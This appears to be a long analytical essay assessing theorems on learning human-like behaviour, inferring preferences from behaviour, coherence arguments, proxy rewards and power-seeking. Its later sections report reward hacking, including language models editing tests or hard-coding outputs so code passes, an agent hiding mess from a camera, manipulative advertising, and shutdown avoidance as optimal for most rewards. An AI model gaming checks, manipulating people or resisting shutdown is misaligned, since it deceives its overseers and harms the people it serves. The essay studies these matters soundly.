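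Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, since real engineers have worse data than Dr. Ingenia. But the proof also makes the task harder than the real one, because the method has to cope with distributions that no human would produce. The result is therefore not a lower bound, because the task in the proof is easier than the real one in some ways and harder in others.

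This dispute is about what the proof establishes, whereas Chollet's critics accepted the no-free-lunch theorem and objected to how he used it. The abstract describes the intractability of creating human-like cognition as something "we formally prove herein", so the claimed theorem includes the bridge premise that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the worst distributions in the class. The paper does not prove this premise, and Guerzhoy's objection seems right. He acknowledges that he has not proved the opposite, and that learning human behaviour might be intractable for some other reason.

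### An easy corner of a hard problem

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling one particular logic puzzle intractable because puzzles of its type are NP-hard. A party illustrates the difference. A host wants to decide whom to invite, subject to these conditions:

- Ana or Ben comes.
- Ben stays away or Cy comes.
- Cy stays away or Ana comes.

If Ana stays away, Ben must come, so Cy must come, so Ana must come, which is a contradiction. Ana must therefore come, and all three conditions hold if Ben and Cy stay home.

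This works because each condition involves only two people. If one half of a condition fails, the other half has to hold, so each decision starts a chain of forced decisions. If the chain ends without a contradiction, every condition it reached is satisfied, and the host never has to reconsider those guests. With 100 guests there are about 10³⁰ possible lists, but the host needs to follow at most 200 chains, two for each guest.

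Conditions could also mention three people, as in "Ana, Ben or Cy comes". If Ana stays away, this condition doesn't settle which of the other two comes, and the host may have to explore a huge number of combinations. Computer scientists call the two-person version 2-SAT, which has fast algorithms, and the three-person version 3-SAT, which is NP-hard. Party planning under conditions is therefore intractable as a general problem, but a host whose conditions all involve two people can use a fast algorithm.

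The whole class of distributions in the Ingenia proof also contains hard cases, and whether human behaviour is one of them is an open question. But a single fixed target cannot be intractable in the technical sense. The paper grants that a human-like program exists, and a method that ignores all data and prints this program is very fast. Nobody knows how to write that method down, but in complexity theory a problem is tractable if a fast method exists, even an unknown one. A proof of intractability therefore has to show that learning is hard within a whole family of targets, such as all the minds that evolution might have produced.

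### Attempts at repair

One could try to rescue the proof by finding hard problems in human behaviour. People can follow algorithms with pen and paper, including ones that scramble their input too thoroughly for anyone to learn the rule from examples. Guerzhoy replies that it is far from obvious that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, since their working memory is small. If they write down the intermediate steps and the training data include these, learning may become much easier. The data may even contain computer code for the same algorithm. Leaving such information out can make the problem impossible, but for reasons that have little to do with whether machines can learn to think. For example, no one can predict messages that a person encrypts with a random key that the learner never sees.

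This repair is even harder because AI-by-Learning only requires Dr. Ingenia's program to beat chance on average. A program that handles conversation and cooking reasonably well can pass even if it fails completely on the rare occasions when somebody computes a cipher by hand.

A successful proof would also have to deal with inductive bias. Convolutional neural networks, for example, learn to recognise images relatively easily because their design suits the structure of natural images. Some learner might have a bias that suits human behaviour equally well. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find one, but he knows of no proof that doing so is impossible.

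### What working systems can show

Van Rooij and colleagues write that existing AI systems fail to meet even the low standard in their theorem. This is implausible if taken literally. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a random guess at the next word of a text is right about once in 50,000 tries, and today's language models are right thousands of times more often. Writing is only one kind of human behaviour, but a substantial one.

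The theorem concerns what happens as situations become more complex, so success at one level of complexity cannot refute it. But this also weakens the claim about decoys, because the theorem implies nothing about how well a particular system copes with situations of a particular size, and people only ever face situations of limited size. Whether a given system is a decoy is therefore an empirical question. Van Rooij and colleagues cite experiments in which apparent similarities to humans disappeared under stricter testing. These experiments are evidence about the systems tested, but a system can also make mistakes because its developers have not yet found a good method, even if one exists.

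Performance across a range of difficulties is more informative than a single score. If researchers measured how much computation it takes to reach the same accuracy on increasingly complex situations, a steep rise would be evidence for intractability and a gentle rise evidence against it. Neither would be conclusive, because polynomial and exponential growth could easily look alike over a narrow range. Suppose the computation required is proportional to n² in one scenario and to 2^(n/5) in another, where n measures the complexity of the situation. When n goes from 10 to 20, the computation quadruples in both. When n goes from 10 to 100, it grows a hundredfold in the first and about 260,000-fold in the second.

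The paper also treats human-like and human-level AI together, though they are different. AI-by-Learning counts a behaviour as correct only if a human might display it in that situation. A chess program that beats every human could fail this test because it makes moves no human would consider. Developers also train AI systems by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, including answers no person has given. Even a valid proof that imitating people is intractable would not rule out machines that match or exceed human abilities through such training.

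## Inferring preferences from behaviour: does unidentifiability make human values unlearnable?

A program can check answers in mathematics, but much of what people want from AI systems can't be checked this way. One proposal is for a system to watch people and infer what they are trying to achieve, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. A program then looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program starts with the policy and tries to infer the reward function that led to it.

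Knowing the reward function can be more useful than copying the behaviour. A driver steers and brakes differently on every road but has the same aims on all of them. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell made this point in 2000 when they called the reward function a "much more parsimonious description of behavior", a remark quoted in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A system that has learned the driver's aims can handle new roads and may drive better than the driver.

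To do better than the driver, however, the system has to tell the driver's aims from the driver's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is never enough to distinguish aims from mistakes.

### Cake and salad

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function R paired with a planner p. The reward function measures how much the person values each action in each situation, on a scale from −1 to 1. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and bad habits. If the person's policy is π, then p(R) = π.

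The observer in their set-up knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so watching for longer would add nothing. The observer's task is to recover p and R.

For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π (Theorem 1). To prove this, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour therefore does not rule out any reward function.

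Suppose Mia always chooses cake over salad. The table gives four explanations, all of which fit her behaviour exactly.

| Mia's planner | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | What this means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | She likes cake and gets what she likes |
| Indifferent: takes cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | She doesn't care what she eats |
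| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | She dislikes cake and always picks what she likes least |
| Tempted: adds 0.5 to anything sweet, then takes the highest | 0.4 | 0.7 | She would rather eat salad but gives in |

The greedy, indifferent and anti-greedy pairs, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, can be built for any policy. The greedy pair's reward function is made from the policy itself, with 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. This looks sensible for a single meal but not for a whole life. If Mia loses at chess, misses a train and mistypes her password, the greedy pair implies that she wanted to do all three.

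More observations don't help. If the observer learns that Mia switches to salad when cake costs more than eight euros, the indifferent planner becomes "cake up to eight euros, otherwise salad", and her reward can still be anything.

Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. Doubling all the rewards, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the best policy unchanged, but this is harmless because the preferences are the same. Different reward functions can also have the same best policy in one environment, but watching a perfectly rational agent in enough environments removes this ambiguity. Observing more environments doesn't remove Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity, because it comes from not knowing how rational the agent is.

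### What a wrong guess could cost

Now suppose a robot has to choose Mia's dinner. Its regret is the amount by which its policy falls short of the best policy for her true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who had studied agents that receive a corrupted reward signal. For any policy π that the robot follows,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

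There is always some reward function for which the robot's regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

To see why, let M be the gap in reward between the best and worst policies, under the reward function where that gap is widest. If the robot falls short of the best policy by x, it beats the worst policy by M − x. Reversing the sign of every reward makes the worst policy the best, so the robot then falls short by M − x. The two shortfalls add up to M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more.

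In the dinner example, the largest possible regret is 2, which occurs when the robot serves a dish worth −1 and the other dish is worth 1. A robot that always serves cake, or always serves salad, risks a regret of 2. With the same values, a robot that tosses a coin has an expected reward of 0 and an expected regret of 1, half the maximum.

The bound is for the least favourable reward function, however implausible. A robot with good reasons to think that Mia doesn't hate both her food and her own choices can do much better in expectation. The bound shows how badly the robot could do without such reasons.

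### Why simplicity does not help

Favouring simple explanations is the usual way around no-free-lunch results. Armstrong and Mindermann make the more surprising claim that this fails for inferring preferences from behaviour. They measure the simplicity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that generates it.

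A few extra lines of code can turn any pair that fits a person's behaviour into any of the three degenerate pairs. The code applies the planner to the reward function to get the policy, then builds the degenerate pair from that policy. For the indifferent pair, for example, it wraps the policy in a planner that ignores its input and adds a reward of zero. If the shortest pair that fits takes a million bits and the extra code takes 100, no degenerate pair needs more than 1,000,100 bits.

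A similar argument applies to the negated reward. If a planner p and the person's true reward R fit the behaviour, so do −R and a planner that treats every reward as its negative. Preferring the simpler pair hardly helps to choose between them, because code that looks for the lowest number is about as short as code that looks for the highest. A robot that settled on −R would try to bring about what the person most wants to avoid.

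Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. A rule that favours simple reward functions selects the indifferent pair, whose reward is always zero, and a rule that favours simple planners selects the greedy or anti-greedy pair. A mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest could meet a requirement that the planner and reward function be about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that counting running time doesn't help.

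Some of this argument is semi-formal. The result about the degenerate pairs holds for programming languages in which the conversions need little extra code, but Armstrong and Mindermann rely on intuition to judge how little is enough. They admit that someone could design a language in which the true pair is written as the single character "0" and every other pair has an enormously long description. No ordinary programming language looks like this, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language that would exclude it.

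A larger gap is that the proof allows the true pair to be slightly shorter than the degenerate ones. Under the standard formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a true pair only 20 bits shorter would be about a million times more probable. Simplicity favours the degenerate pairs only if the true pair is longer, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture.

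They argue for the conjecture on the grounds that separating what people want from their errors takes a lot of information that is not in the policy. In one experiment, people's offers for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of these people has to state how much of each offer was a mistake. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, across cultures and within them, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Still, the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might have separate parts for goals and for planning, in which case the true pair would need little extra code. The conjecture is plausible but far from certain, and the sign problem doesn't depend on it.

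### Does this make values unlearnable?

Unidentifiability makes human values unlearnable only if the learner may not assume anything about how people's actions relate to what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann don't accept this restriction. They conclude that learning preferences requires simple "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and they write that the unidentifiability result is "no reason for despair".

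The best evidence that human values can be learned is that people infer each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. The unidentifiability theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Someone who sees Mia burn her hand on a stove, for example, assumes she didn't mean to. A machine might be able to infer preferences with such assumptions too, though somebody would have to state them or find another way to build them in.

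The theorem still matters in practice because a wrong assumption about the planner is harder to detect than an ordinary wrong inductive bias. A learner with the wrong inductive bias makes bad predictions, and its designers notice. But all four explanations of Mia's diet predict that she will eat cake tomorrow. A company could predict its customers' behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about what they want, and no further prediction test would reveal the mistake.

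Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they love the products. They show that even a small doubt about which preferences are real can give manipulation a higher expected value than leaving people alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone left alone achieves an outcome worth 0.3 by their real preferences. The system could instead manipulate them into pursuing something trivially easy, which is worth 1 by the new preferences and 0.25 by the real ones. If the system gives a 10 per cent probability to the idea that whatever people end up pursuing is what they want, the expected value of manipulation is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325, which is more than 0.3.

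People with inconsistent preferences may not have a definite reward function to find, which would be a deeper problem than unidentifiability. This objection seems partly right, and people should be suspicious of a system that claims to know someone's exact values. But many preferences are not in dispute, such as wanting to avoid burns and catch trains, and a system that gets those right has learned a lot about human values.

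### Speech and brain data

The theorem still applies if we ask Mia what she wants, because her policy covers everything she would do, including what she would say. A planner can produce the sentence "I wish I ate more salad" from any reward function, just as it can produce the choice of cake.

Speech helps only if the observer assumes that people usually mean what they say about their wishes. This assumption is reasonable in everyday life and eliminates most of the strange explanations, but it is only approximately true. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and people may also fail to notice some of their own biases.

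The theorem covers only observers who know the policy and nothing else, so it does not cover observers who also have brain data. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice has a hand that only one unlikely holding can beat, but Bob is betting with great confidence. She stays in. She may want the money and think her cards will probably win it. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will.

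If Alice were a computer program, her code could show what she prefers. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and stay in if it was above one half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and stay in if it was below one half. But this works only if the variable called "chance of winning" stands for that chance, and brains have no such labels.

Interpreting brain data therefore requires an assumption about what the activity represents. Neuroscientists can test parts of that assumption, for instance by checking whether a signal rises and falls with the actual odds. They would still have to decide which signals count as values. A signal that reliably drives Mia towards cake could represent her preference or a temptation that overrides it.

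### Learning with imperfect assumptions

The most common assumption in practice is noisy rationality. Under this model, people are more likely to choose options they value more, and the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value. If Mia chooses cake over salad nine times out of ten, the model implies that she values cake about 2.2 units (ln 9) more than salad.

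But suppose she actually values salad 1 unit more than cake, and temptation adds 3.2 units to cake whenever it is in front of her. She will behave exactly the same way. The model then gets even the direction of her preference wrong, and data from a thousand more meals will only increase its confidence. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate study errors from wrong assumptions of this sort in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

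Even a small error in one parameter can matter. Say someone is torn between a pleasure worth 1 unit today and a health benefit in ten years. If the observer assumes that the person discounts the future by 5 per cent a year, the observer will infer that the benefit is worth about 1.7 units to them when it arrives. At 10 per cent a year, the inferred value rises to about 2.9 units.

Researchers have also tried to learn the planner from data instead of assuming it. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a flexible planner that can be adjusted gradually, like a neural network. This could give better estimates of the reward than a wrong assumption about the person's bias. But the flexible planner was only an approximation, and using it instead of an exact one reduced accuracy far more than learning the bias improved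 it. They recommended combining data with what psychologists already know about human biases. Learning the planner doesn't avoid the theorem, because it still requires an assumption about how the person plans. In a similar attempt that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, that assumption is the planner's starting point, which is noisily rational and then adapts to the behaviour.

A known bias can make preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person can go for one of two rewards but might fall into a hole on the way. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism learns more from the optimist than from the rational person. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) also cites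 work in which modelling people's uncertainty or mistakes improved estimates of their preferences.

Recent mathematical work mostly takes the planner as given and studies what remains ambiguous about the reward. For noisily rational agents in a fixed environment, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the reward is identifiable only up to "potential shaping", apart from actions that the agent never takes. Potential shaping works like a deposit. Suppose a person loses three points on entering the kitchen and gets them back on leaving or when the episode ends. The total reward for every route from the same starting point then changes by the same amount, so the person's choices stay the same and an observer can't detect the deposit.

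A further assumption can remove this ambiguity as well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) fixes the scale with a normalisation that sets a chosen combination of rewards in each situation to a known value. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that the reward is exactly identifiable under one such normalisation, in which some known policy has an expected reward of zero in every situation. If Mia is noisily rational and tossing a coin between the two dishes is worth exactly zero to her, then cake must be worth 1.1 and salad −1.1. These results don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because they assume what the theorem leaves open.

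An observer may not need to know an agent's exact values. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines the case where the observed agent is an AI system rather than a human. It considers which actions the system might take in new conditions, given the different beliefs about the world that would fit its past behaviour. If all of those beliefs would lead to acceptable actions, the ambiguity is harmless for that purpose.

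### Every policy maximises something

The reward function that gives 1 for whatever an agent does and 0 for everything else also plays a part in a dispute about what advanced AI systems will be like. An agent maximises expected utility if it ranks uncertain options by their average utility, weighted by probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can be described in this way if and only if its preferences satisfy four conditions:

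- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which one the agent prefers.
- Continuity: a small enough chance of something much better or much worse doesn't reverse a preference.

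Some writers on AI safety have argued that an agent which doesn't maximise expected utility can lose things it values for nothing in return. They argue that advanced systems will avoid such losses, and so will maximise expected utility. Many of them add that such systems will probably pursue goals, gather resources and resist being switched off.

Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that, whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function that rates that exact history above every other. A robot that twitches at random maximises a utility function that gives the highest value to precisely those twitches. Saying that a system maximises some utility function therefore excludes no behaviour, and cannot by itself imply that the system has goals in the ordinary sense.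 Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts this as technically sound but thinks it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals.

The claim that a person maximises utility rules out some behaviour once the utility function is restricted. Suppose someone pays a cent to swap soup for salad, another to swap salad for cake, and a third to swap cake for soup. They end up with the soup they started with and three cents less. No utility function that depends only on the person's final food and money fits this behaviour, but one that depends on the whole history can, since the person may enjoy trading in circles.

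In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley raises a different objection to the argument. He examined the theorems cited in its support and found none stating that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid pointless losses. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't involve losses. "Dutch book" results, in which a bettor accepts bets that together guarantee a loss, constrain only the bettor's beliefs. The complete class theorem concerns inferior strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

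Thornley mainly challenges completeness. An agent might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. If it still has no preference, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

Such an agent can protect itself from exploitation by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Otherwise, it might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, which would leave it a dollar poorer. The rule blocks the second swap, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and the dollar it gave up. Thornley shows that the rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it knows what offers are coming. The rule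 would cause trouble only if every remaining option were worse than something the agent had turned down, and an agent that looks ahead would avoid that position.

In the comments on the post, Shah replied with a small theorem: if an agent has a fixed price for every swap and nobody can drain its money through a cycle of swaps, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. Shah agreed that no coherence theorem exists in Thornley's sense, but he found the definition odd because people often leave out assumptions when they state a theorem in words. Another commenter thought that Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness, but those who claim that advanced AI will have complete preferences are the ones who need to show why.

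Shah and Thornley both think the theorems don't establish that an AI system will have goals. Shah added that there are plausible arguments that it will, and that these don't rely on coherence.

*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defends the weaker claim in its title. The best support for this claim comes from how developers train AI systems. They usually reward results, such as a working program or a won game. A system that goes in circles or wastes its resources gets worse results, so training tends to remove these habits. A utility function that values going in circles for its own sake is still logically possible, but such training gives little reason to expect one. *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?* lists a related argument by Steven Byrnes, that powerful agents will care at least to some extent about future states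 of the world.

This defence is convincing as an account of a tendency, but it depends mostly on the premise about training. It also leaves open which results a system will pursue, and how far ahead. A chess program, for example, chooses moves that win games but doesn't try to acquire more computers.

Designers might also choose to leave some preferences incomplete, which Thornley has argued could make AI systems safer. For example, an agent with a preferential gap between staying on and being switched off might not make even a small sacrifice to stay on. Training on results could close such a gap, though, and only experiments can show whether it does.

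## Theorems on proxy rewards and power-seeking, read as predictions about trained agents

Developers can rarely write down exactly what they want from an AI system as a reward function, so they usually train it on a proxy that is easier to measure and roughly tracks the real goal. For instance, a company that wants helpful answers may reward answers that people rate highly. Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises the proxy reward but makes the system worse at what its developers want.

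A 2022 theorem on proxy rewards and a slightly older one on power-seeking are both about sets of possible policies or reward functions. People sometimes cite the first as proof that any imperfect proxy will end in reward hacking, and the second as proof that advanced AI systems will seek power, but neither theorem describes how training picks one agent out of the set.

### A camera that counts clean rooms

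A policy's return is the total reward it collects on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In symbols, there must be policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ is the return under one reward function and J₂ the return under the other. If no such pair exists, the reward functions are unhackable, and a change that raises the proxy return can never lower the true one.

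Suppose a household robot has three possible policies. Its owner wants clean rooms, but the robot's reward is the number of rooms that look clean to a camera.

| Policy | Rooms cleaned (true return) | Rooms counted (proxy return) |
|---|---|---|
| A: cleans one room and stops | 1 | 1 |
| B: cleans two rooms and hides the mess in the third behind a sofa | 2 | 3 |
| C: cleans all three rooms but leaves a mop lying in one of them | 3 | 2 |

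Switching from C to B raises the count from 2 to 3 but leaves the owner with one fewer clean room, so the two reward functions are hackable. If training moves the robot to the policy with the highest count, it ends with B. That leaves the owner worse off if the robot started with C, but better off if it started with A, with two clean rooms instead of one. If training moves the robot from A to C and then to B, raising the count at each step, the owner gets the best result by stopping at C.

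### Almost every proxy is hackable

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions, if the set of policies contains an open set, meaning that some policy stays in the set after any small enough change to its action probabilities. Two reward functions are then unhackable only if they rank the policies in the same order, or if one of them gives every policy the same return.

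The set of all policies meets this condition because policies may choose actions at random and the probabilities can change gradually. The set of policies whose return is within a fixed margin of the best also meets it, as does the set of nearly deterministic policies. The result therefore still applies when we consider only well-trained agents.

An unhackable proxy can become hackable when the robot is allowed to choose at random. Suppose the camera covers only two of the rooms and can't be fooled, so that A, B and C get counts of 1, 2 and 2. No policy with a higher count cleans fewer rooms, so the proxy is unhackable. But if the robot may also choose its policy at random each morning, it could take C with a probability of 3/4 and A with a probability of 1/4. It would then clean 2.5 rooms on average and get an average count of 1.75. Switching to B would raise the count to 2 but lower the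 number of clean rooms to 2. Unless all three policies get the same count, ruling out every such reversal requires C's count to be higher than A's and B's to be exactly halfway between them, as with the true returns. The proof is harder for robots that randomise separately at every step, but the result is the same.

Gradual changes between policies aren't possible when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any true reward function on such a set, some proxy is unhackable even though it doesn't rank the policies identically. The two-room camera is such a proxy if the robot can only follow A, B or C. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a minor condition that the original statement left out. If each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, the points must not all lie on one line. Two points always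 do, and with only two policies of different true value, any proxy that gives them different values either matches the true ranking or reverses it.

This exception covers the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment. Strictly speaking, it also covers the policies that a given computer can store, because the computer's memory is limited. But it guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, not that the designer's proxy is unhackable. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that chooses which of three equally important rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

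### From a reversed pair to a bad result

Predicting that every imperfect proxy will be ruinously gamed requires more than a reversed pair. Training must also end at a policy much worse than the one it started from, or at least much worse than one it passed on the way. The definition of hackability doesn't require this. It is also symmetric, so a proxy for washing dishes can count as hackable because some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, even though no one expects a dishwashing robot to find that policy during training.

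Skalse and colleagues use much the same example to explain why their definition is arguably too strict, and write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". But they conclude that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized", which doesn't follow from their theorem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* similarly calls reward hacking "inevitable" on any set of policies that contains an open set, although its theorem guarantees only a reversed pair.

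The same paper studies agents that plan using a learned model of their environment. It proves that, with trivial exceptions, any imperfect model ranks some policies in the wrong order, but it also shows that a sufficiently accurate model makes no large reversals over a short enough planning horizon. Suppose each step has a reward between 0 and 1, and a reversal counts as large only if the model rates one policy more than 1 point above another that is actually better by more than 1 point. If the model's probabilities for what happens next are never off by more than 1 percentage point, there are no large reversals when the agent's effective planning horizon is at most 11 steps. With a hundredth of that error, the limit is 101 steps.

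*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why optimizing a proxy reward can first raise the true reward and then lower it. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Suppose a walker wants to get as far north as possible but follows a compass that points 60 degrees too far east. In an open field, the walker still makes some progress north. Then the walker reaches a fence running from north-west to south-east. South-east is closer to the compass direction than north-west is, so the walker follows the fence south-east and loses ground. With a compass error below 45 degrees, the walker would have turned north-west and kept gaining.

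Karwowski and colleagues tested many small simulated worlds, such as grids, with proxies that lay between two randomly chosen reward functions. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true return rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. The other experiments showed no such drop, although the theorem implies that practically all of these proxies are hackable. Optimising a hackable proxy therefore does not always cause harm, but the 19.3 per cent figure comes from random rewards in toy worlds and is not a forecast for commercial systems.

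A designer who knows how inaccurate the proxy could be can stop training before the true reward starts to fall. If the compass may be off by up to 60 degrees, the walker should stop as soon as a fence forces a turn of more than 30 degrees from the compass direction, because further steps could lead away from north. A rule of this kind prevented every drop in the experiments, but it also gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It can fail if the proxy is less accurate than the designer believed.

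*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving. A reward function counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true return than the base policy had. By this definition, a robot that ends up with policy B has hacked the camera if its base policy was C, but not if it was A.

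With this definition, they can prove a guarantee:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The gains are improvements over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the reward under that policy. The correlation is r, and χ² (the chi-squared divergence) measures how far the trained policy's situations and actions differ from those of the base policy. Suppose r is 0.8. If training improves the proxy by 0.9 and χ² is 1, the true gain is at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375. If training improves the proxy by 1.1 but χ² rises to 4, the bound is (1.1 − 1.2)/0.8, which is below zero, so the theorem no longer guarantees a true gain. An imperfect proxy can therefore be safe to optimise if the agent's behaviour stays close enough to the base policy's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses this more lenient definition, and proves a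 theorem that rules out hacking under it.

Skalse and colleagues, however, describe a 2020 result by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which optimising a proxy that leaves out some of the things people care about can push the true return arbitrarily low. The proof assumes, among other things, that each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. Anyone arguing mathematically that proxies end in disaster would do better to start from a result like this one, but would need to defend its assumptions.

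### Reward hacking in practice

The best evidence that reward hacking is a real problem comes from observing trained systems. Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents in five simulated tasks with proxy rewards known to be imperfect. In the traffic task, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely.

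The table gives the median true return over five training runs. Higher is better, so −1 beats −2, but the rows use different scales.

| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the proxy, with a penalty for leaving the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
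| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

In all five tasks, training on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy, and training with the penalty did better. But the last column uses the penalty strength that worked best, which a developer who can't measure the true return would have to estimate. The chatbot's "true" return was also just the score from a larger learned reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train a chatbot directly on that score because they found that enough optimisation could hack it too.

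These tasks were partly chosen to illustrate reward hacking, so they don't show how common it is. Skalse and colleagues mention earlier work that built proxies for nine settings and found hacking in five. They also list well-known cases. One program drove a boat in circles to collect bonus items instead of finishing the race, and a robot meant to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, which scored well under the learned reward. More recently, developers and outside testers have reported that some language models asked to write working code instead edited the tests, or wrote programs that gave the right output only for the test cases.

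This record of observed cases is good evidence that developers should expect some reward hacking and check for it. The strength of that evidence and the truth of the hackability theorem do not depend on each other.

### One end state against three

Some writers on AI safety expect advanced agents to seek power because money, influence and staying switched on help with almost any goal. This is called the instrumental convergence thesis. Critics have replied that these writers are projecting human instincts onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the question mathematically. They study optimal policies, which collect as much reward as the environment allows. They define the power of a state as, roughly, the best return an agent could get from that state, averaged over a range of reward functions.

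Suppose an agent must choose between two branches. The left branch leads to a single end state, and the right branch leads to a junction where the agent can choose any of three others. The agent stays forever in the end state it reaches, and it cares only about its long-run average reward. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 7, 4, 2 and 1 to the four end states. The 7 is on the left branch in 6 of them and on the right branch in 18, so going right is optimal in three quarters of the assignments.

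If the four rewards are independent draws from any one continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to be the best, so the best one lies on the right branch with probability 3/4. The argument relies on symmetry. For any rewards that make the left end state best, swapping its reward with that of each right-hand state in turn gives three sets of rewards that make the right branch best. The right branch also offers more power, since if the rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the agent can expect a reward of 1/2 on the left and 3/4 on the right.

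If the single end state on the left means being shut down, and only an agent that keeps running can reach the others, then avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. Nothing in the model resembles a human instinct, so the result is a valid reply to the critics on that point. But the result depends on how much the agent values later rewards. Turner and colleagues show that in a similar example, with rewards drawn independently from one distribution, either branch is equally likely to be optimal for an agent that cares only about its next step.

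### Goals drawn at random and goals produced by training

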